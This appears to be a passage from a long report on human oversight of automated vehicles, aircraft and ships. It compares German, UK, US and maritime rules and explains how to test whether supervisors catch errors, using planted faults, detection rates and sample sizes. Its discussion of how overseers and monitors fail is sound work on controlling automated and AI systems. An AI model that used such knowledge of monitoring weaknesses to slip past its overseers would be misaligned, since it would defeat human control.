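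- a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, vehicle, electrical or aerospace engineering
- training from the vehicle's manufacturer
- a driving licence for that class of vehicle
- proof of reliability, including a criminal record certificate and no more than three penalty points

The manufacturer's training is probably the most useful of these for catching errors, because it has to cover how the driving functions work. An engineering degree is less directly relevant, because a supervisor mainly needs to know when this vehicle is likely to misread a road.

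The supervisor may delegate work to people with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. These assistants need no engineering qualification but must repeat the manufacturer's training at least once a year. The training must cover significant changes to the vehicle and end in a practical test with simulated malfunctions. Some research supports simulating malfunctions, since experience of faults improved checking in Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's experiment. Oddly, the ordinance requires the yearly test for the assistants but not for the supervisor who directs them.

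After a vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and document the result, before ending the condition. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, someone must remove it at once, and the investigation follows later. A vehicle without conventional controls can leave the condition only if the supervisor initiates this.

A documented investigation is a barrier to careless clicking, but it takes time. In the earlier example of 3,000 cars that each need help once an hour, 30-second answers kept 25 people busy. If each request instead required a five-minute investigation, the work would occupy 250 people. An operator would have a strong incentive either to build vehicles that stop less often or to reduce the investigation to a standard sentence.

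The ordinance also lets the authorities enforce the power to intervene. To obtain approval for an operating area, the keeper must prove that deactivation and the release of manoeuvres are possible there at all times. The authority must withdraw the approval if this is no longer assured. It has no equivalent duty when the supervisor's evaluations are poor, and their quality is much harder to inspect than a radio link.

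There is little experience of how these rules work at scale. In February 2026, Bitkom, a digital industry association representing companies with an interest in lighter rules, complained in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that Germany's move from trials to regular operation was stalling. It called for more practical and affordable rules. The May 2026 amendment did not change the supervisor's duties from the November 2023 version of the Act.

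### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can safely and legally travel autonomously. It travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A manufacturer therefore cannot meet this test by relying on an attentive driver or a remote employee to catch the vehicle's mistakes.

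The Act distinguishes two arrangements. In the first, a "user-in-charge" is in a position to control the vehicle but is not driving it. They have immunity from prosecution for how it drives while the self-driving feature is engaged. The vehicle may issue a "transition demand", after which the user has a set period to take control. Before that demand, the user has no duty to evaluate the vehicle's decisions, and the law does not treat them as overseeing it.

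In the second arrangement, the vehicle travels with no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. This responsibility goes beyond responding to requests from the vehicle, since an operator that only waits for requests may never detect a problem that the vehicle has missed. Licensing regulations made under the Act determine how much the operator's staff must see, know and be able to do.

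The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it needs such regulations before it can work. In June 2025, the government said it would allow small commercial pilot schemes from spring 2026 and aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

### The United States

The US federal government regulates vehicle safety, while the states largely decide who may operate vehicles. Federal vehicle safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. They do not specify what a remote assistant must be able to see, how quickly the assistant must answer or how many cars one assistant may handle.

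The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly acts after something has gone wrong. A standing order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving, and the agency can investigate defects and seek recalls. The Waymo car in Austin hit nothing, so the order's crash-reporting duty would not have alerted NHTSA to the agent's wrong answer. The agency can still use its defect powers in such cases, as its separate investigation into school buses shows.

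Congress has debated a national law for automated vehicles since 2017, when the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act but the Senate did not. A bill of the same name from early 2026 would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. Manufacturers that relied on remote assistants would need to explain in the safety case why the assistants' answers can be trusted. The bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by the end of its current term in early January 2027.

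### Ships

The main rule for a ship's officer is Rule 5 of the 1972 collision regulations, an International Maritime Organization (IMO) treaty that predates most of the automation on the bridge. It requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing" and by all other available means, so that the crew can fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. Rule 7 adds that nobody should make assumptions from scanty information, especially scanty radar information.

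Together, these rules require people to evaluate automated outputs using an independent source, which is more than Article 14 requires. An officer who only acknowledges a radar alarm has not kept a proper lookout. The Royal Majesty case shows the limits of such a rule, because the ship's lookouts reported the red lights on Nantucket but the officer did not act on the report.

The IMO's safety convention, SOLAS, also protects the crew's power to act by requiring that they be able to switch immediately from automatic to manual steering where traffic is dense, visibility is poor or navigation is otherwise hazardous. They must also test manual steering after prolonged use of the autopilot, which gives them some practice with the controls they would need in an emergency.

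Autonomous ships do not fit these rules easily, since a ship without a crew has nobody on board to see or hear. The IMO is therefore developing a code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, and its bodies have agreed that a human master should be responsible for every such ship, whatever its degree of autonomy. The master need not be on board but should have the means to intervene when necessary. This requires the master to know when intervention is necessary, so the control centre's equipment matters as much as the command link.

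The IMO's timetable provided for a voluntary code in May 2026, followed by a period for gathering experience. A mandatory code is due to enter into force on 1 January 2032.

### The regimes compared

| Rules | Presence | Evaluation | Knowledge of limits | Power to intervene | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People assigned to oversee the system in use | The system must make it possible | Yes, including awareness of automation bias | Disregard, override, reverse or stop | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest; reaches most vehicles only through sector law |
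| EASA's AI proposals | A workable role; may be remote or absent at Level 3 | Supported by suitable explanations | Information and training | Override and recovery | Not binding |
| German technical supervision | On call, without constant watching | Required before releasing a manoeuvre | Manufacturer's training | Deactivation at any time | In force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | User-in-charge or licensed operator | None for the user; the operator must detect problems | Left largely to detailed requirements | User takes over on demand; operator responds | Enacted, with full implementation planned for late 2027 |
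| US federal rules on remote assistance | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | Defect and crash-reporting powers only |
| IMO rules for conventional ships | Lookout at all times | Full appraisal by all available means | No assumptions from scanty information | Immediate manual steering in hazardous conditions | In force |
| IMO principles for autonomous ships | A responsible master, possibly ashore | Not settled by the principles | Not settled by the principles | Means to intervene when necessary | Mandatory code planned for 2032 |

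## Testing whether the oversight works

Most approval logs, like the release records that German law requires, cannot show whether anyone judged the output. An employer or inspector has to test a person to find out whether they catch errors.

### Why approval logs prove little

Suppose a tool suggests 10,000 headings to a controller, and one in 1,000 is wrong. A controller who rejects only the ten wrong headings agrees with the tool 99.9% of the time, and one who clicks "accept" without looking agrees 100% of the time. A controller who accepts all ten wrong headings and rejects ten correct ones also agrees 99.9% of the time. The logged agreement rate can therefore be the same whether a controller catches every error or none.

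Because nearly all outputs are correct, the agreement rate mostly reflects how the person responds to correct ones. A controller who catches 90% of the errors and wrongly rejects 1% of the correct headings agrees with the tool 98.9% of the time. If the controller stopped catching any errors, the rate would rise to 99.0%, and a manager would be unlikely to notice the change.

A useful test needs outputs that someone other than the overseer knows to be right or wrong. The tester can plant wrong outputs, or check real ones independently afterwards.

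### Two rates, sensitivity and threshold

The tester has to measure the catch rate and the false override rate together, because a controller could catch every error by rejecting every heading, or avoid all false overrides by accepting every heading.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, explains how the two rates are connected. Gaube and colleagues apply it to oversight: the person gathers cues that something is wrong until there are enough to justify intervening. The theory separates two properties:

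- *Sensitivity*: how well the person can tell wrong outputs from correct ones.
- *Response threshold*: how much evidence of an error the person needs before rejecting an output.

Both can be calculated from the two rates:

sensitivity = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false override rate)

threshold = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false override rate)]

Here *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(90%) is 1.28 and *z*(10%) is −1.28. A threshold above zero means the person leans towards accepting.

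| Controller | Catch rate | False override rate | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Ben | 59% | 1% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Carla | 90% | 1% | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| David | 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Ben and Anna are equally good at telling wrong headings from correct ones, but Ben misses four times as many errors because he needs more evidence before he rejects a heading. This is perhaps because his manager questions every override. A better display might not change how much evidence he needs. Carla can tell the headings apart better than either of them, while David is guessing.

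Sensitivity alone is not enough either, because Anna and Ben have the same sensitivity but let through very different numbers of errors. The better threshold depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a needless override. The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for correct and wrong outputs, so the tester should always report the two rates themselves.

### Walk-throughs and simulator trials

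The easiest test to run is a walk-through. An assessor sits at the real desk with someone who does the job and goes through each serious kind of error, asking what would make the person notice it and what they could then do. Gaube and colleagues intend their template for this kind of review. When they applied it to a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the checking to the other. A pilot and a dispatcher who both approve a route could each rely on the other in the same way.

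A walk-through tests whether staff can catch an error, but doesn't measure how often they do. It can mislead because staff tend to describe the official procedure, and because assessors can only ask about faults they have thought of. Assessors can reduce the first problem by watching a busy shift and asking staff to demonstrate each step.

In a *simulator trial*, the person works through a realistic series of outputs, some of which the tester has made wrong. The trial measures both rates and can include faults too dangerous to plant in live work. Each planted fault should come with all its side effects, unlike the one in Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX.

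The main weakness of a simulator trial is that participants know they are being tested. They expect faults and usually encounter far more of them than they do at work.

### How many planted faults are enough

If a controller misses 5% of wrong headings, the chance of catching 59 planted ones in a row is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. A tester who sees a controller catch all 59 can therefore be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 5%. Showing a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 planted wrong headings with none missed, since 0.99^299 is just under 5%.

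A test that allows no misses is hard on good overseers. Someone who misses only 1% of errors has a 55% chance of catching all 59. The tester can allow a few misses by planting more faults:

| Misses allowed | Faults needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Faults needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

With two misses allowed in 124 faults, the same overseer passes 87% of the time. The tester has to choose the row before the trial begins, because adding faults after a miss until the result looks good invalidates the confidence level.

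Waiting for real errors is seldom practical. At one wrong heading about every ten shifts, 59 would take nearly 600 shifts.

All these numbers assume *independent trials*, meaning that the result for one fault does not affect or predict the result for another. People break this assumption when they recognise a fault they have already seen, stay alert after catching one, or warn their colleagues. Planting several faults in the same shift also breaks it, because how tired the person is affects each result.

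Differences between people also matter when a tester pools their results. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month study of airport X-ray screeners. In its statistical model, differences between screeners accounted for about 10% of the variation in detecting threats, and differences between one screener's sessions accounted for another 3%. Suppose ten controllers each face 30 planted faults, and results for the same person have a correlation of 0.1. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the 300 trials give as much information as about 77 independent ones (300 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.1)). That is enough to support a claim about a 5% miss rate but not a 1% rate.

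A pooled average can also hide a weak performer. If nine controllers catch 95% of the faults and one catches 45%, the average is still 90%.

### Planted faults in live work

Planting faults during real work avoids the artificial setting of a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues call such faults "canaries" and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. In transport, planting faults is acceptable only if the planted output cannot affect a vehicle. A company could send a remote assistant a question about a recorded scene and discard the answer. Showing a controller a false heading for a real aircraft is much riskier, because the controller may plan other traffic around it even if the software blocks the instruction.

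Airports have used this method, called *threat image projection*, for years. While a screener looks at X-ray images of passengers' bags, the system occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to one of them. The screener then learns that the threat was not real. Many airports record the share of planted threats that each screener finds (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they screen again.

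Airports can test screeners by planting threats in the images they search and measuring how many they catch. The same method can be used at a control desk, but the catch rates do not carry over, because screeners search images instead of approving an automated verdict. Riz à Porta and colleagues report an average catch rate of 88% at one European airport, and cite earlier studies with figures of about 80% and 90%. Buser and colleagues found a rate of about 86% among 41 screeners, who spent less than four seconds on an average image. About one image in 45 contained a planted threat, and staff screened each of those bags a second time for safety.

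The screeners also sent 11% to 12% of all bags for a manual search. The researchers could not calculate a false override rate from this, because the data did not show which of those bags contained something prohibited. Even this well-established system therefore provided only one of the two measures.

Planted threats can also look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them and estimated that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying openly on a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. A screener can catch an image because it looks odd without being good at finding hidden weapons.

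Covert tests of American checkpoints found far higher failure rates. Fortune (2015) reported that investigators posing as passengers got weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. *TSA Airport Checks Are 'Disturbingly' Bad at Spotting Weapons* (Bach, 2017) reported a failure rate of around 80% in a later operation. These results are not directly comparable with the catch rates for planted images, because the covert testers were trying to get past the whole checkpoint, including metal detectors, pat-downs and procedures. An employer who tests only whether staff can read a screen may miss a weakness elsewhere in the operation.

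The tests also need checking. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit for the US Congress, found that the Transportation Security Administration had incomplete data from threat image projection and had not analysed them nationally. The agency had also discovered that earlier results from one of its covert testing programmes were unreliable and that the pass rates probably overstated real performance. It hired a contractor to run independent tests.

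### Why frequent planted faults flatter the result

People miss more targets when targets are rare. The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

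The session also differed from normal work because the radiologists knew that it was a study and that no patient depended on the answer. But Evans and colleagues point out that people would be expected to try harder with apparently real patients, so low motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses.

People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they require more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the amount of evidence people required rose considerably, while their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not consistently change. The shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. With rare targets, that feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. A controller may get similar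 confirmation that nothing was wrong each time an accepted heading turns out well.

Few of these comparisons used targets rarer than one in 100, but many faults in transport are rarer than that. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting exceptionally rare items. If an employer plants faults in one of every 50 outputs to test whether staff catch an error that occurs once in 1,000, the test will probably overstate how often they catch it.

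Planted faults also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked people to search for two rare letters, T and O, among similar shapes. When they added trials that always contained one of the letters, people found more of that letter in the ordinary trials, but no more of the other. Similarly, a controller who has seen many planted traffic errors may become better at catching traffic errors but not wind errors.

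The improvement can last after the planting stops. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, describes an experiment in which screeners found more threats during a set that contained many, and stayed better at finding them when they became rare again. A live test held just after a simulator session may therefore give an unusually good result. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of frequent targets in earlier research increased false alarms as well as detections.

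One remedy is to plant faults at two rates and compare the results. If controllers catch 90% of faults when one heading in ten is wrong and 75% when one in 100 is, the employer should expect them to catch less than 75% at one in 1,000. A large unit can test at close to the real rate. At one planted fault per 1,000 headings, 59 faults require 59,000 headings, which 20 controllers handling 100 per shift would reach in about 30 shifts each. The result would describe only the unit as a whole, because each controller would see only about three faults.

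### Reviewing outputs that people approved

A reviewer can also check whether a sample of approved outputs was correct. This is the only one of these tests that checks for real errors missed by the person who approved them. The reviewer should not know what that person decided, and needs evidence unaffected by any mistake that person made. For a heading based on an old wind forecast, this evidence could be the radar record of where the aircraft went.

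Small samples are of little use when errors are rare. If one heading in 1,000 is wrong and the controller approves them all, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no wrong heading. A sample of about 3,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. A reviewer can save time by concentrating on risky outputs, such as those the tool marked as uncertain. If 1.2% of these are wrong, a sample of about 250 has the same 95% chance of containing an error, but the reviewer learns nothing about outputs the tool was confident about.

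Hindsight can also distort a review. A reviewer who knows that two aircraft came too close may judge that the heading was obviously wrong, even if the controller had no sign of it at the time. The reviewer should record separately whether the output was wrong and whether the person overseeing it could have known.

Independent review is also a safeguard if it happens before outputs take effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. However, employing a second person costs more.

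### Reading overrides and near misses together

Override records cover errors that people stopped, and near-miss records cover some of the errors that nobody stopped, so either is misleading alone. Overrides may fall because the tool has improved or because people have stopped checking. The second explanation becomes more likely if near misses rise at the same time.

Most wrong headings do no visible harm, because no other aircraft is in the way, so counting only the missed errors that lead to near misses makes the catch rate look too high. Suppose that in one year a unit's controllers correctly overrode 18 wrong headings, and two other wrong headings led to near misses. Counting only those 20 errors gives a catch rate of 90%. But if only one missed error in ten leads to a near miss, the two near misses imply about 20 missed errors, and the catch rate is 18 out of 38, or about 47%.

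The true ratio is usually unknown, and people may not report near misses that could get them into trouble. These records are most useful for finding kinds of error that the tester did not think to plant.

### Warning signs in the records

Ordinary logs can't prove that oversight works, but they can give an employer reason to investigate.

| Warning sign | What may be wrong | Possible innocent explanation |
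|---|---|---|
| People approve outputs faster than anyone could read them | They are clicking to confirm | They had judged the situation before the output appeared |
| Nobody overrides anything | Nobody is checking, or staff fear the consequences | The tool is better than expected |
| Every record gives the same reason | Staff are pasting in text to complete the form | The form offers too few choices |
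| Performance falls late in shifts | Staff are tired or overloaded | The late work is harder |

A calculation can show how suspicious a lack of overrides is. If one output in 1,000 is wrong and a person catches 90% of the errors, 5,000 outputs should produce four or five correct overrides, and the chance of none is about 1%. If there are none, the person is probably catching far fewer errors or the tool is making fewer than expected. Reviewing approved outputs can help to tell which.

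Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at trends as well. It is a bad sign if people spend less time on each review while approving just as often, spend no longer on complicated outputs than on simple ones, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

Performance can fall, hold steady or improve during a shift. EU rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, but Buser and colleagues let some screeners continue for up to an hour and found that their catch rate declined only when they had many images per minute. These screeners also decided faster as time went on. An earlier study they cite found a similar pattern, with the catch rate falling from 94% to 87% after 30 minutes under a high workload. In breast cancer screening, by contrast, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that performance mostly improved with time on task. An employer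 should compare early and late results at similar workloads before deciding how long people can work.

These measures lose their value if staff are judged by them. If a company requires at least ten seconds per approval, staff can wait ten seconds and then click. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data for performance reviews. Staff who fear this have a reason to make their records look good.

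### A verdict on an invented control desk

A hypothetical operator runs driverless shuttles that stop when something blocks them and propose a manoeuvre, which a supervisor at a control desk approves or rejects. The supervisor sees live camera images and can open a list of temporary road closures on a second screen. The operator claims its supervisors provide effective oversight because they reviewed every proposal and agreed with 99.8% of them.

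An assessor first goes through the supervisors' job step by step. Supervisors can see obstacles on the cameras, but they have to open the closure list to discover that the shuttle's map is out of date. The assessor then plants 60 faulty proposals among 240 correct ones in a simulator, and another 60 among 11,940 real proposals during two months of live work. The software withdraws each planted proposal before a shuttle can act on it.

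| Measure | Simulator | Live work |
|---|---|---|
| Planted obstacles caught | 39 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Planted map errors caught | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Overall catch rate for planted faults | 95% | 70% |
| False override rate | 5% | 0.15% |

Supervisors opened the closure list for almost every proposal in the simulator, where they expected faults, but for only one in 50 during live work.

The assessor also examines the real proposals. Supervisors rejected 24, of which six were wrong and 18 correct. In a random sample of 3,000 approvals, three more proposals were wrong, all because of an outdated map. That suggests about 12 missed errors among all 11,916 approvals, so supervisors caught roughly six of 18 wrong proposals, or a third. With only three errors in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 71%. It is probably lower than the 70% for planted faults because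 map errors are more common in real work than in the test.

The assessor concludes that the supervisors provide oversight for visible obstacles. With two misses in 40 trials, the assessor can be 95% confident only that the miss rate for obstacles is below about 15%, and a stronger claim would need more trials. When the map is wrong, the supervisors mostly confirm the shuttle's proposals, so the operator should not count them as a safeguard against map errors. The assessor recommends showing any closure on the proposed route beside the camera images, then repeating the live test with new map errors.

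## What to do when the conditions cannot be met

Showing road closures beside the camera images may be enough to fix the shuttle control desk, but for some outputs no similar change would let a person check them. Emergency braking is over before a driver can judge it. A supervisor who receives 1,000 proposals an hour has 3.6 seconds for each. A remote assistant who sees only the label "speed limit 50" cannot tell whether it is right. In these cases, the designer has to change how the vehicle operates, find another way to catch the errors, or prove that the system is safe without the person.

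### Slow down or restrict the operation

Halving a vehicle's speed roughly doubles the time a person has to act. Suppose a shuttle attendant needs six seconds to notice an obstacle that the automated system has missed and stop the shuttle. If the obstacle becomes visible 200 feet ahead, the shuttle reaches it in about 4.5 seconds at 30 mph and about nine seconds at 15 mph, so the attendant is a real safeguard only at the lower speed.

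An operator can also limit where and when a vehicle runs. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites research from 2013 and 2014 that put the accident rate of unmanned aircraft at about 100 times that of piloted general aircraft, mainly because of poorly designed controls and displays. But drones have done well in sheltered places, such as inside storage areas or underneath large structures, where a person keeps strategic control and automation does part of the flying.

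Restrictions create risks of their own. Drivers stuck behind a slow shuttle may overtake it dangerously, and a ferry limited to calm water needs a plan for when the wind rises halfway across. Operators will also want to relax the limits after a few months without trouble, but such a short record is weak evidence of safety.

### Add an independent technical monitor

A technical monitor is a separate device or program that checks an output and blocks or corrects it if it is wrong. A monitor is well suited to catching map errors, because comparing each proposed path with a list of closed roads is simple, and supervisors rarely did it during live operation. A monitor also works at the same speed all night, and its maker can test it more thoroughly than a complex driving system.

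A monitor's value depends on the information it uses. Suppose all of the roughly 18 wrong proposals in the shuttle example involved closed roads, and a monitor catches 90% of the closures on the road authority's list. If the list is complete, about two errors remain, compared with the 12 or so that the supervisors let through. If the list omits six of the closures, about seven errors remain, including six that the monitor cannot catch because the closures are not listed.

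A monitor can also block correct outputs or conflict with another safeguard, as TCAS did with the air traffic controller at Überlingen. The designer has to decide in advance which safeguard takes priority and test the two together.

### Make the safe stop the default

A British train brakes if the driver does not respond to its warning horn, while the runway sequencing assistant applies its new sequence if the controller does nothing. Stopping by default is usually the better model for a remote assistance desk. If nobody answers a driverless car's request, the car should stay where it is. German law already requires a driverless vehicle to bring itself to a safe stop when its radio link fails.

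With this default, an overloaded, distracted or disconnected person can no longer approve a manoeuvre by failing to respond. But the stopped vehicle creates a new danger, because it may be on a level crossing or in front of a fire station. The designer needs to specify where a vehicle may wait and who will move it if it stops in the wrong place.

Aircraft cannot stop in flight, so they need a default other than stopping. If a controller has not responded to a suggested heading, a system could keep two aircraft at different altitudes until the controller has time to review it. No default helps if the system fails to detect that it needs an answer, or if a person answers wrongly, as in Austin.

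### Move human judgement to design, approval and fleet monitoring

The agent in Michigan had to answer a question about one bus while a car waited. A company's engineers could instead decide in advance that its cars will wait for any stopped school bus to drive on. A regulator could examine that rule before approving the cars, and analysts could review recordings of the fleet around buses. All these people have more time and information than the agent did, and can consult each other.

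But a mistake in such a rule affects every car. At the 400,000 rides a week that Waymo reported, a fault that affects one ride in 10,000 would occur 40 times a week. If analysts took three weeks to find and correct it, it would occur about 120 times.

Fleet monitoring also helps only if someone acts on what it reveals. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew enough to order a change to the flight manual, but the 737 MAX kept flying and a second one crashed. EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask how an applicant will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. They should also ask what findings would lead to the fleet being grounded, and who could order it.

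Moving people away from the vehicle can also make accidents worse. Calvert and colleagues describe a 2017 review in which Wróbel and others considered how 100 shipping accidents would have unfolded if the ships had been autonomous. The reviewers judged that groundings would have been less likely, but that groundings and fires would have had worse consequences because nobody would have been on board to deal with them.

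### Stop counting the person as a safeguard

A designer can also keep the person but assume that they will catch no errors. The system then needs stronger evidence that it is safe on its own. Aviation has long applied this logic to the software tools that engineers use to build and check aircraft software.

*Tool qualification* means showing that such a tool is dependable enough for a particular job. The rules are in two industry standards, DO-178C for airborne software and DO-330 for tools. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises both as acceptable, but not the only, ways to meet its requirements. The table follows the explanation in the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020).

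| Tool | Independent check of its output | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler, which turns source code into a program that runs | Tests of the finished software | None |
| Generator, which turns diagrams into source code for the most critical software | Engineers compare the code with the diagrams | None |
| The same generator | None | Highest level, with 76 objectives |
| Checking tool, which can miss errors but cannot introduce them | None | Usually the lowest level, with 14 objectives |

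If a tool only looks for errors, an independent check has to include the work that the tool replaced. An engineer who reads the message "no errors found" and signs the form has not done that work. The same applies to someone who approves generated code without comparing it with the diagrams. Neither approval verifies the output, so the tool still needs qualification.

Under EASA's similar principle for AI tools, mentioned earlier, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk if a safety-related activity relies on an output that nobody has fully and independently verified.

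Suppose an AI tool examines photographs of engine blades for cracks. If an inspector also examines every blade without seeing the tool's results, the tool may need no qualification. If the inspector examines only the blades that the tool has marked as cracked, the organisation is relying on the tool alone for the rest, even though a qualified inspector signs every report.

This rule does not directly cover a system that flies an aircraft or suggests headings to a controller, but a similar principle is emerging for operational systems. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA proposes to base the assurance required of an AI system on its level of authority and its effect on safety. A system whose outputs take effect unless someone objects would then need more assurance than one that only informs a person who decides independently.

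### What a safety case can claim

A safety case that cites a human check should treat the share of errors the person catches as a claim that needs evidence. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, treats a reviewer's success rate as either a measured quantity or an openly stated assumption. It also warns that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance if reviewers cannot do the checking.

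Suppose one in every 1,000 manoeuvres a shuttle proposes is wrong, and its safety case allows no more than one wrong manoeuvre in 100,000. The operator meets this target on paper by assuming that supervisors catch 99% of the errors. The table compares that assumption with the figures for real errors from the earlier control-desk test.

| Basis for the supervisors' catch rate | Catch rate | Wrong manoeuvres per 100,000 proposals |
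|---|---|---|
| The operator's assumption | 99% | 1 |
| Estimate from real errors | 33% | 67 |
| Lower end of the plausible range | 15% | 85 |
| Supervisors merely confirm | 0% | 100 |

If the supervisors merely confirm the system's outputs, the shuttle misses its target by a factor of 100. The operator then has to improve the driving system, add a monitor or restrict the route until the shuttle meets the target using the last row of the table. It can keep the supervisors to report police closures or record decisions, but those duties do not reduce the number in the table unless evidence shows that they prevent errors.

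Proving that a system is safe without a person can take a long time. As a rule of thumb, the system must make about 300,000 proposals without an error to show that its error rate is no higher than one in 100,000. A desk that handles 6,000 proposals a month would need more than four years, and a major software update could make the earlier results irrelevant. A simulator can produce cases faster, but the operator must then show that the simulator reproduces the faults that occur on the road. Until there is enough evidence, a narrower service may be the only defensible one.

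### The pilots' case for human authority

Pilots' associations fear that arguments of this kind will end with nobody in the cockpit able to overrule the automation. ECA and IFALPA, the European and international associations, want AI systems to offer pilots options and never a fixed outcome, according to their joint position paper from December 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. The pilot should see how the system selected the options and how confident it is, choose one or none, and be the one to start any action. Pilots must also be able to override any automation that receives input from an AI system.

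Their best argument concerns situations that the designers did not foresee. Outside its design domain, an AI system may stop giving answers or invent one without any sign of this. The pilot may then be the only source of a better answer. The Lion Air 737 MAX accident supports this view. The crew who flew the aircraft the evening before the crash saved it by switching off automatic stabiliser movement.

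The associations also argue that control must match accountability, so pilots who have to answer for a decision need enough understanding and authority to change it. If pilots and an AI system share a decision, ECA and IFALPA expect unclear liability to tempt people to avoid blame instead of seeking the best outcome. Most people who have studied the "moral crumple zone" would probably agree.

IFALPA's *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025) adds the practical test that taking control should require no exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX would have failed it.

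Two aviation cases show how far the position applies. The slow case is a diversion of the kind COMBI is designed for, in which the crew have several minutes to choose an airport. The fast case is a TCAS instruction, when a collision may be less than a minute away.

The associations' position suits the diversion well, because the crew can compare the suggested airports, reject them all and ask for others. In the TCAS case, a menu of options would waste time and could lead both crews to choose the same direction. IFALPA itself has joined the controllers' federation in urging pilots to follow TCAS. The sensible compromise is to let pilots override such a system in an exceptional danger, such as high ground below, but not to require their consent each time. ECA and IFALPA wrote about AI, and TCAS is conventional software, but an AI system that had to coordinate two aircraft in seconds would have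 the same difficulty offering options.

### Evidence that intervention can make results worse

The opposite view is that people should stay out of decisions that a system makes better than they do. The best-known evidence is now somewhat old. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

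On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54.

One set of experiments illustrates this with the same design and different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
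|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the hotel task, participants were poor at both and overruled too many of the AI's correct answers.

The 2024 analysis found an average loss, but *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that it found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. A much larger follow-up on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers and found a loss again. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But across the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations.

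*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests there may be little to gain from combining human and AI judgements. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the items, so even a perfect method of choosing between them could not have raised accuracy above the AI's own by more than 8.9 percentage points. Simply combining their judgements raised it by 0.4 points.

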